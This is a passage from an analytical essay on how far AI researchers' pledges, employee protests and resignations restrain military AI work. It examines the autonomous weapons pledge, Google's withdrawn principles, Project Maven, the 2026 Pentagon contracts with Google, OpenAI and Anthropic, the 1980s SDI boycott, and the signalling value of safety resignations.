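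Walsh and his colleagues had leverage because a university needs visiting researchers, joint papers and a good reputation abroad. A boycott by professors would do less harm to a company that recruits with high salaries and publishes little, and almost none to a secret government laboratory.

### Google's AI Principles

Google made its own promise in June 2018, days after it told staff who had protested against Project Maven that it would not renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed uses the company would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, as quoted in City AM's *Google chief executive Sundar Pichai sets out AI principles*.

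Google's promise covered more than the 2018 pledge in one respect, because it also applied to weapons under human control. But Google wrote and interpreted the promise itself, and could withdraw it. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out at the time that Pichai did not specify how anyone could hold the company to it. He also said Google would continue military work outside combat.

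On 4 February 2025, Google removed the whole passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its AI principles page. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) confirmed the removal by comparing the page with earlier screenshots. Hassabis, by then head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika published a blog post the same day. They argued that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, but they did not mention the old promises, according to Fortune (2025). Senator Markey's office complained about this omission in its *Letter to Google on AI principles revisions*.

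Hassabis had signed the 2018 pledge as an individual, and the new principles did not release him from it. He could defend the revision without breaking the pledge if he thought Google should build weapons that leave the decision to kill to a person. It is unclear from the blog post whether he held that view.

Google's deletion of its promise was more useful to outsiders than the promise itself. In July 2025, five months after the deletion, the Pentagon gave contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By early 2026 Google had entered a Pentagon contest for software to control drone swarms. Anyone watching the page where the promise had appeared would have had up to a year's warning that Google was reconsidering this kind of work, but would not have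 learned that it was building a weapon. A developer that planned to break a treaty in secret would leave its public promises in place.

### What the signers did later

Musk's conduct comes closest to a visible breach. He signed the 2017 letter and the 2018 pledge. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* reported that his companies SpaceX and xAI had entered the same drone contest as Google, for a $100 million prize. Entrants had to turn spoken commands into instructions for a swarm of drones. Later phases would include acquiring targets and finally engaging them, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

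Tangermann, in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, treats this as a plain reversal. It certainly goes against the spirit of the documents Musk signed, but whether it breaks their wording is unclear. The pledge covers a swarm that an operator can order to clear an area while the software chooses whom to attack, but not one in which a person names each target and the drones work out how to reach it. The companies did not sign the pledge, but that would hardly excuse Musk, who runs both and promised not to support such weapons. The public facts show that the work is close to what the pledge rules out, but the contest is secretive and the details that would settle the matter are not public.

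In September 2026 the Pentagon also appointed Musk to Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare (Stanciuc, 2026, *Project Meridian*). The four-paragraph order creating it calls for American dominance in new ways of fighting built on AI, autonomy and robotics (Turse, 2026, *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*). Musk's advice to the study would count as "support" under the pledge if he recommended weapons that kill without human approval.

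Google withdrew from the drone contest on 11 February 2026, after its proposal had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although The Next Web notes that the official reason was a lack of resources. If the review was decisive, this is the best evidence that some commitment restrained a signer's employer, though it is less clear that the commitment was the pledge. Google had already dropped its own weapons promise, and the reviewers may have worried about the law, the company's reputation or its staff. The contest continued with other companies, and outsiders learned of Google's withdrawal only through a leak on 28 April, eleven weeks later.

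That same week Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose" (Tom's Hardware, *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*). DeepMind, which develops Gemini, had signed the pledge. It is unclear whether the pledge covers supplying a general-purpose model, because Gemini is not itself a weapon and the Pentagon may never let it control one.

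A former colleague thought the individual signers should have done more. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) says he asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a signer, to use his influence against the deal. Dean publicly joined a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons, but Turner does not believe Dean tried to stop Google's own contract. Turner also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, but nothing came of it. Stuart Russell, an academic signer who had campaigned against these weapons for a decade, told a conference that its organisers would try to poll members on a statement backing Anthropic. By Turner's account, neither the poll nor the statement appeared.

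Turner is a party to the dispute and acknowledges that readers cannot verify his accounts of private conversations. Even if everything he reports is true, Russell broke no pledge, since he had promised not to take part in building such weapons but had not promised to speak out whenever someone else might build them. This defence is weaker for Dean and Hassabis, because they lead the work on the model that Google was selling. But outsiders could not distinguish a signer who argued against the contract in private and lost from one who never objected.

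These cases cannot give a rate of compliance, because they involve famous people at companies that journalists follow, and the list has thousands of other names. The entries also give the jobs people held when they signed, so Musk still appears as the head of Tesla Motors and a co-founder of OpenAI. An inspector who wanted to know how many signers later worked on autonomous weapons would have to trace them one by one, and those in secret projects would be the hardest to find.

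### When a general-purpose model chooses the target

Suppose a DeepMind researcher signed the pledge in 2018 and has since improved Gemini's ability to interpret images, intending it for hospitals. A military unit then uses the model to pick out targets in drone footage. If an officer reviews each target and decides whether to strike, the researcher has kept the pledge, even if the officer approves a hundred recommendations an hour and rejects none.

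If the unit removes the officer, the model becomes part of a lethal autonomous weapon. If Google knows this and keeps supplying the model, it is supporting the weapon's use in any ordinary sense of the word. Whether the researcher is also supporting it depends on how broadly "support" is defined. If every contribution counts, anyone who publishes a good method for recognising objects will probably break the pledge eventually, and researchers could keep it only by leaving the field. If only work intended for a weapon counts, almost nobody who builds general-purpose models could break it.

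The sensible reading is somewhere in between. She breaks the pledge if she carries on after learning, or having good reason to suspect, what the model is doing. Read this way, the pledge places a real obligation on her that she can keep. But her compliance then depends on information she is unlikely to receive, because the unit is working on a classified network. She could act in good faith for years while her work was doing exactly what she had promised not to support, and an inspector could learn nothing about the weapon from her silence.

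Google's old principle would not have resolved this, because Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone. The same problem would arise under a treaty on AI research whenever a method developed for permitted work turned out to be useful in a prohibited training run.

### Physicists and the Strategic Defense Initiative

American physicists had avoided part of this problem in the 1980s. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, including weapons in space. In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures from colleagues who pledged to refuse its money. By the organisers' count in May 1986, about 6,500 academics had signed, including 57 per cent of the faculty across the country's top twenty physics departments.

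| | Strategic Defense Initiative pledge | Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Scientists and engineers at universities | Any person or organisation that signs |
| What they promised | Neither to seek nor to accept the programme's money | To take no part in such weapons and give them no support |
| How long it lasts | In effect, as long as the programme | No end date, though it stands in for missing laws |
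| Who could see a breach | Anyone able to look up who held the programme's grants | Usually only people inside a project |

The physicists had defined their pledge by the source of the research money, not the purpose of the research. They did not need to agree on whether a given laser experiment was really for a weapon, because they only had to know who was paying for it. But a signer could do identical work with money from another military office and still keep the pledge.

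The organisers also knew the size of the group they were recruiting from, so they could report that 57 per cent of the physicists in leading departments had signed. The autonomous weapons pledge has 5,218 signatures but no such total to compare them with, so it cannot show what share of the relevant researchers would refuse the work.

The boycott was a limited check on the programme. Defence contractors and government laboratories did most of the work, and the head of the programme's research office reported receiving many more university proposals than he could fund. When a professor at a leading department turned down the money, someone else was usually willing to take it. Researchers can slow a project that depends on their particular skills if most of the best of them refuse to work on it, but nobody has shown that the boycott slowed this one.

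The boycott may have had more influence through Congress, which repeatedly gave the programme less than Reagan requested. The signers had shown legislators that many of the people best able to judge the technology thought it dangerous or unworkable, and were willing to give up grants over it. But Congress had other reasons to spend less, including the budget deficit and the effect on arms control, and an American Physical Society panel reported in 1987 that it would take a decade or more of research to learn whether the proposed beam weapons could work. The programme survived until 1993, when the Clinton administration renamed it and turned it mainly towards ground-based defences.

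All of this concerned a lawful programme that the government had announced on television. The physicists gave Congress valuable information about expert opinion, but they did not reveal a hidden project, which is what an inspector would need them to do.

### The UN talks

Most of the AI researchers who campaigned against autonomous weapons wanted a law. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, 128 states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), and the states left open whether the instrument will be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree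 to more talks* (2026) reports that the outcome included no firm commitment to restrain the weapons.

Researchers deserve some credit for this, but there is no way to separate their influence from that of the human rights groups and sympathetic governments that campaigned over the same years. A small group of academics, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and it helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. Diplomats held an expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, more than a year before the first mass letter, and the company founders who signed the 2017 letter were welcoming a decision governments had already made to begin formal talks. Support for a ban grew afterwards, from 22 states in April 2018 to nearly 100. The letters gave campaigners an unusually good argument, which was that the people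 who could build these weapons did not want to.

The opposition is more informative because the governments that rejected binding rules, which include some of the largest arms producers, are the ones a ban would most need to restrain. Eleven years of letters and pledges, signed by many of the most respected people in the field, did not persuade them. The Pentagon plans to establish its new Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, more than a year before the drafting period ends.

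## Employee protests from Project Maven to the Pentagon contracts of 2026

Employees who protest are objecting to something their company is already doing or about to do, whereas researchers who sign a pledge are usually promising to refuse work they haven't been offered. Protesters therefore tend to know more about the work in question than pledge signers do, and they put their jobs at risk. Their clearest success came in 2018, when Google gave up a Pentagon contract after thousands of its staff objected. In 2026 Google signed a much broader Pentagon contract despite objections from its staff.

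### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software that could pick out as many as 38 categories of objects in the footage, including vehicles. Google joined in September 2017 on an 18-month contract, working through a Virginia company called ECS Federal. The Intercept described this as an attempt to hide Google's role. That may be right, but ECS was also an obvious company to work through. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD*, it had been the programme's main support contractor since September 2017.

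Most Google staff heard about the project about five months later, when information about it appeared on an internal mailing list. A week or so after that, in early March 2018, Conger and Cameron broke the story on the technology site Gizmodo in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, using sources whom Google had not authorised to speak. Some employees were outraged, and others thought the project raised ethical questions that the company should discuss. Google replied that it was supplying open-source software for use on unclassified video, that a person would review whatever the software flagged, and that the uses were "non-offensive". The Pentagon would not name its contractors.

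Employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". Published counts of the signatures range from 3,000 to nearly 5,000 because people kept signing for two months. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported more than 3,100 signatures on 4 April. *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (Fortune, 2018) reported that the total had passed 4,000 by the start of June. It was close to 5,000 by 6 June.

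*'The business of war'*, by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, records that a Google spokesman said in April that most signers had added their names before the company could explain the project. But at least 900 more people signed after the explanation. Fortune (2018) reported in mid-May that about a dozen employees had resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a letter of their own.

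On 31 May The Intercept (2018) published leaked internal emails about the contract. Executives had played down the contract as worth only $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. The next morning Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff there would be "no follow-on to Maven" when the contract ran out in March 2019.

### How far the protest restrained Google and the Pentagon

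The protest did restrain Google. Greene told the same meeting that the company would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for it, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*. Executives rarely attribute a decision to their critics so plainly, and Google was giving up work it had expected to become lucrative.

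However, Google did not cancel the contract, which had about half its term left when Greene spoke. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using the algorithms, which another company maintained, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its work for Maven.

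The protest may also have affected a larger contract. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth about $10 billion. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* reports the company's two reasons: it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles, and it lacked some of the necessary security clearances. Since the lack of clearances might have ruled Google out anyway, JEDI is weaker evidence of the protest's influence than Maven is.

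The Pentagon soon found other suppliers. Microsoft began Maven work in 2019 for $30 million and Amazon in 2020 for $20 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) instead named the defence software company Palantir as the successor. Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, doubts that any one company simply took over, because public records do not show what Microsoft and Amazon went on to do. According to Kraus, Palantir had been working since 2018 on a platform for displaying Maven's results, a different job from Google's. That platform became the Maven Smart System. All six branches of the US armed forces now use Maven, and NATO bought its own version in 2025.

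The protest may have slowed the Pentagon down. One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for delaying the software, and claimed that without the delay, an American drone would not have killed ten Afghan civilians in Kabul in 2021. His claim about the civilians is hard to assess, because he had an obvious interest in making it and Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time in its early days.

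### What outsiders learned about Maven

The public learned of Google's contract from the leak, not the protest. Conger and Cameron's sources disclosed the customer, the programme and its purpose, which would have been enough for an inspector to start asking questions. The letter came a month later and revealed how many employees objected, but it added no facts about the project. The second leak revealed the expected revenue. But the leaks and the protest are hard to separate completely, because the people who talked to journalists had probably joined the argument on the mailing list, and the growing list of signatures gave journalists a reason to stay interested.

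The military had reportedly been using Maven's software against the Islamic State since December 2017, about three months before the first article based on the leak. An inspector who depended on Google's staff would have missed the period between the signing of the contract and the software's first use in combat.

Jack Poulson, a researcher who had left Google in 2018 over a secret search engine for China, uncovered Microsoft's and Amazon's Maven contracts through his research group, Tech Inquiry. Microsoft employees had shown they were willing to object to military work when they published an open letter against their company's bid for JEDI. But JEDI was public, and Microsoft had taken on the Maven work quietly. Similar work for the same programme therefore led to a loud protest at Google and, as far as is publicly known, none at Microsoft or Amazon.

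Maven also became harder for outsiders to learn about. Soon after the controversy, the project became exempt from freedom of information requests, and its budget is classified. Google closed its internal social network and many of its internal mailing lists, according to Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven. News of Maven had spread through a mailing list, so a similar project at Google today would be less likely to reach the press that way.

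### Why Google gave way

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, offers two explanations for successes like this one. The first is that AI researchers form an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and what should be done about it. Nuclear scientists and strategists were such a community before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These groups are most persuasive when the issue is new and uncertain, their members have access to decision-makers, and they are more united than their opponents. It also helps if they have good data and join the debate before its terms are fixed. Google had no published policy on military AI in early 2018, and its engineers were the natural authorities on what the software might do.

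Belfield's other explanation is bargaining power, meaning the ability to harm the other side if there is no agreement and to withstand the harm to oneself. AI specialists were scarce. Estimates of their number worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and people with little experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. Hassabis said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there were too few of them to meet demand. Google also sells mainly to the public, so bad publicity hurts it more than it would hurt Palantir, which relies on a few large clients.

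Bargaining power fits the timing better. Employees had already made their ethical arguments by early April, when Greene was still defending the contract. She gave it up only after more signatures, a dozen resignations and a second damaging leak. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees at the time and could easily spare a dozen. The risk for Google was that others might follow them, or that the best graduates would go elsewhere.

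Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, because other protests by similar people did not succeed. Belfield mentions the open letters that technology workers wrote in 2018 against contracts with American immigration agencies, but the outcome was still unresolved when he wrote. He chose his examples to illustrate a wave of activism and did not compare them with a group of failures, so his conditions are plausible but untested reasons for success.

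Belfield also describes employees as "veto players", who must agree before anything can change. On this view, the government, company managers and staff all had to consent before AI companies would work widely with the military. This overstates the staff's power, because Google's employees had something close to a veto over Google's participation in Maven but no influence over Microsoft's. Some doubted that they could keep blocking projects even at Google. When the Chinese search engine came to light in August 2018, two anonymous employees wrote that opposing one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

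### Dismissals in 2024 and 2025

By 2024 Google was treating protesters more harshly. On 16 April that year, employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine employees. Google kept the contract and dismissed 28 people the next day. Within a week it had dismissed about 50, including some who, according to the organisers, had taken no part.

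Microsoft dismissed employees too, but it later met part of their demands. In April 2025 it removed two engineers who had interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary celebrations to protest against its work for the Israeli military. In August it dismissed four more people after demonstrations at its headquarters, including a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

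The protesters had been campaigning for more than a year, but Smith acted seven weeks after the Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and he credited the Guardian's reporting. An earlier Microsoft review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The staff had put the subject on the company's agenda, but Microsoft seems to have needed a specific, documented allegation before it would withdraw a particular service. The rest of its business with the Israeli military continued.

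As with Maven, the concession followed a leak that gave outsiders facts they could check. This suggests that companies respond to the kind of information an inspector would want, which is mildly encouraging for inspectors but less so for anyone relying on large numbers of people to object.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic was supplying its Claude models to the Pentagon under a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use and gave the company until 27 February to agree. Anthropic's managers refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the armed forces and their contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

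While the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, it was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of those two companies responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses. More than 200 people had signed by the day of the deadline, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450 signers, about half of whom gave their names. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 on 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly a thousand.

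The signers believed the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. Reece (2026) quotes their explanation: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." John Schulman made the same argument from common knowledge for *Pacing the Frontier* a few months later. But the signers were reassuring one another, and the decision belonged to executives who had not signed. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that same Friday.

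An outsider would have learned little about either company's plans from the number of signatures. Of the 450 Engadget counted, almost 400 came from Google and only about 50 from OpenAI, yet OpenAI signed with the Pentagon two months before Google did. Google employs far more people, so OpenAI may well have had the higher rate of signing per employee, but an inspector who worked that out only afterwards would have had little warning from it.

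The Decoder reported that more than 100 people working on AI at Google wrote separately to Jeff Dean, asking the company to adopt Anthropic's two limits for Gemini. In March, more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity and backed a company that had already refused, so the brief could not directly restrain their own employers. It did give the court the views of people who build competing models and might not have been expected to support a rival.

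OpenAI provides the best evidence that protest could still have some effect. Its Pentagon agreement angered employees, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned. Customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, thought the published wording gave some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, but noted that OpenAI had released only a small part of the contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

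It is impossible to say how much of this was due to the staff, since customers were complaining at the same time and could take their money elsewhere. The protest may have changed the terms on which the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models, but OpenAI kept the contract.

### Google's classified contract

In April 2026 news leaked that Google was close to its own agreement to put Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter urging the company to "reject any classified workloads", which they thought was the only way to ensure that Google would not become associated with serious harm. About 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google went ahead with the agreement within days. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

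Under the contract, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Bullock reads the contract as also requiring Google to adjust its safety filters if they prevent the government from doing something lawful. Another expert called the terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

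| | Project Maven, 2018 | Gemini on classified networks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Google supplied | Image-recognition software for drone footage | A general-purpose model that already existed |
| When the press found out | About five months after the contract began | Shortly before Google signed |
| Signatures against it | More than 4,000 by the time Google gave way, about 5 per cent of Alphabet's staff | About 1,000, roughly half of one per cent |
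| Other suppliers | Microsoft and Amazon joined one and two years later | Seven other companies made similar agreements at about the same time |
| Result | Google let the contract lapse | Google kept the contract |

The press found out sooner in 2026 than in 2018, but the protest achieved less. This suggests that early warning is not the main thing staff need to restrain their employer.

### Why the later protest achieved less

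Nolan's sources offered several reasons. Google could point out that its rivals had accepted similar terms. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, on 1 May. Google could also cite the legal and commercial risks of refusing. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had just shown how large those risks might be, whereas nobody had punished Google for walking away from Project Maven in 2018.

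Laura Nolan, the former engineer, blamed layoffs. Technology companies have been cutting staff to pay for AI, which some managers hope will replace engineers, so a threat to resign worries them less. She also thought that closing internal forums had made organising harder. A DeepMind researcher who asked for anonymity said that many colleagues did not know about the contract, or even about the letter, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating. Turner says in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he learned from a group chat, at 11.45 at night, that Google had signed.

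These explanations are all plausible, but OpenAI's experience suggests that some matter more than others. OpenAI hired from the same labour market and faced the same government, yet it promised to change its contract. The clearest difference is that OpenAI's agreement attracted intense publicity and an immediate reaction from customers. Google's agreement came two months later, when the subject was no longer new, and the company said as little about it as possible. The anonymous researcher thought Google hoped people had "moved on". Layoffs may have weakened the protest at Google, but they cannot explain why OpenAI conceded more.

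Belfield had allowed for some of this. He wrote in 2020 that the experts' opportunity for influence might shrink, though probably not disappear, as the issue became less novel and the terms of the debate became more fixed. He also expected universities to train more specialists, which would weaken the workers' position unless demand for them grew as fast, and he left open whether it would. But he expected companies to go on depending on highly skilled people who could not easily be replaced. That may still be true of the people who build leading models, but their skill gives them less control over how anyone uses those models.

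Google's engineers had to do work specifically for Maven, and the company could stop that work. Gemini was already finished and on sale when the Pentagon asked for it. An engineer who disapproves has no military project to refuse, because the Pentagon benefits from the same improvements as everyone else. She would have to stop improving Gemini altogether to withhold her labour from the Pentagon. The one exception would arise if Google had to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, because the few people qualified to do that work could refuse.

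Turner did not think he could win by numbers. He hoped that Dean would threaten to leave, since losing its chief scientist would have been disastrous for Google. Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the contract, and guesses that Dean never made the threat, because otherwise the final terms would have contained at least some binding limits. This inference is weak, as Dean might have made the threat and Google might have refused to give in. But nobody has shown that the most valuable researchers have lost their leverage, since there is no public sign that any of them used it over this contract.

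### Google DeepMind since May 2026

The contract still stands, and several people have left over it. Turner left on 9 June. A Google director resigned the same month, complaining that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). Dean had left by early August, although nothing public connects his departure with the Pentagon. In October the BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

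One of them, the researcher Andreas Kirsch, said that Google appeared to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and seemed to know little about them, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews. If he is right, Google's staff would be poor witnesses to what the military does with Gemini. They could describe the contract and the model, but the Pentagon is using the model on networks they cannot see.

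Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in the same month. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle 2026) reports that she had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids. The day after the Pentagon agreement became public, she stopped working as a private protest, using up her sick leave and holiday, but this had no visible effect on Google. She told the BBC that colleagues were afraid of retaliation and that, in principle, she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. Google says it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

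Other employees want a union. Belfield counted the lack of one among the workers' main weaknesses, along with non-disclosure agreements like the one Liguori described. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee on 12 November to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The committee settles disputes over union recognition in Britain. A union official said that managers had treated earlier talks about voluntary recognition as a "box-ticking exercise", while the company said it had acted in good faith throughout.

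Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported on 1 December that a vote was coming soon and that the union would negotiate for about 1,200 people in London (Bot Mutiny puts the number at roughly 1,000). The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially projects that would let armed forces automate killing. British law would require Google to respect the result of the vote, but the union would still have to negotiate the right to refuse.

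Such a right would protect an employee who refused to adapt Gemini to choose targets. It would do much less for one who improves Gemini in general and objects to how it is used. It could also produce a dated record of who refused which project and why, which no protest so far has provided. An inspector with access to that record would learn more from it than from a petition signed by a thousand employees.

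### How often such protests succeed

Maven appears in almost every discussion of protest by technology workers, which raises the question of how typical it was. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) compares 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build or use AI. The objectors included employees, individuals harmed by a system, campaign groups and regulators. Pi and colleagues took candidates from a public database of AI incidents, two earlier academic collections and the news. After removing duplicates they had 87, and they kept those in which identifiable people had made explicit demands of an identifiable organisation. They stopped adding cases when they no longer learned anything new from them.

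They found that success was often partial, reversible or limited in scope. The Maven protest's success was all three, since Google finished the contract, other companies joined the programme, and by 2026 Google was supplying the Pentagon again. Outcomes depended on how tangible the harm was, how visible the campaign became, whether anyone could enforce a concession, what the organisation would lose by giving way and whether it had alternatives. The last two factors fit the contrast between 2018 and 2026 well. In 2018 Google could drop Maven and lose one contract, but by 2026 it had seen the Pentagon try to cut a competitor off from the whole defence market.

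Pi and colleagues also classified the ways in which organisations resist. Some restrict protest, as Google did when it fired employees over the Nimbus sit-ins. Others avoid scrutiny, and Google's silence about the Gemini contract would be an example. Others make strategic concessions, which make promises harder to judge at the time. Google's decision to let the Maven contract lapse looked like a change of policy in 2018 but now looks more like a pause of several years.

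The 43 cases cannot show how often protests succeed. Pi and colleagues deliberately chose a variety of well-documented, high-impact disputes rather than a representative sample. Their sources would not include an employee who complained to her manager without success, or one who quietly persuaded her manager to drop a project. Calculating a success rate would require a list of the contracts that staff might have opposed, including those that nobody did. That list would include Microsoft's and Amazon's work on Maven, which the public knows about only because an outsider searched for it.

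## Public resignations over safety

Most employees who protested against military contracts kept their jobs, and those who left were usually objecting to work the press had already exposed. Other researchers have resigned because they thought their employers were developing AI too carelessly, and insiders know a good deal about this that journalists don't.

AI researchers who object to their employer's approach to safety face a choice that the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think an organisation is getting worse can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about an organisation's standards are often the first to leave and would have been its most effective critics.

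Hirschman also saw that some people can never fully leave. Parents who move their children from a state school to a private one still live in a society that the state school helps to educate. A researcher who quits an AI company still has to live with whatever it builds, so she has a reason to keep arguing from outside. A public resignation combines exit with voice. Her leaving restrains the company if it cannot easily replace her, and what she says helps an inspector if it is new.

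### What giving up shares shows

Outsiders often judge a resignation by what the researcher gave up. Economists call an act a *costly signal* if it would not be worthwhile for someone who was only pretending. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. Suppose a researcher would gain *b* from the publicity of resigning and lose *c* in pay and shares. If she does not believe her warning, she will resign only if *b* is greater than *c*. If she does believe it, she also gains *m*, the value to her of acting on her conscience, and will resign if *b* + *m* is greater than *c*. When the pay and shares are worth more than the publicity, only believers resign, so outsiders can infer that a researcher who resigns is sincere.

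This reasoning applies whether or not the warning is true, since a sincerely mistaken researcher values her conscience just as much. Her resignation is evidence of danger only if she was convinced by something she saw inside the company and would have been less likely to see at a safe one. If published arguments convinced her, outsiders can read them too and learn nothing more from her resignation.

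The researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 came close to the ideal costly signal. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left after four months, two months before his shares would have become his to keep. Somebody who only wanted attention could have waited and kept the shares too. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which might gain from a scandal at Anthropic, but he criticised OpenAI just as publicly.

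A resignation over safety is a weaker signal when the person leaving is already rich. After a later resignation from OpenAI, some internet users sarcastically proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how much they have cashed in, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. An inspector would want the same figures, because resigning is a greater sacrifice for a newcomer than for a veteran who has already sold shares worth millions.

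### The OpenAI departures of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024. He said he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI", according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. An inspector would have had no direct way to test his judgement of OpenAI's leaders.

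His departure also helped to expose OpenAI's exit paperwork, which outsiders could check. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and threatened those who refused with the loss of shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although by his own account the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Vox reported the terms that May. Altman then acknowledged that the documents were a problem and promised to revise them, according to Longterm Wiki.

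This is the clearest case of a safety resignation helping to change a company's conduct, though OpenAI changed its contracts, not its research. As with Project Maven, the company gave way after journalists obtained documents.

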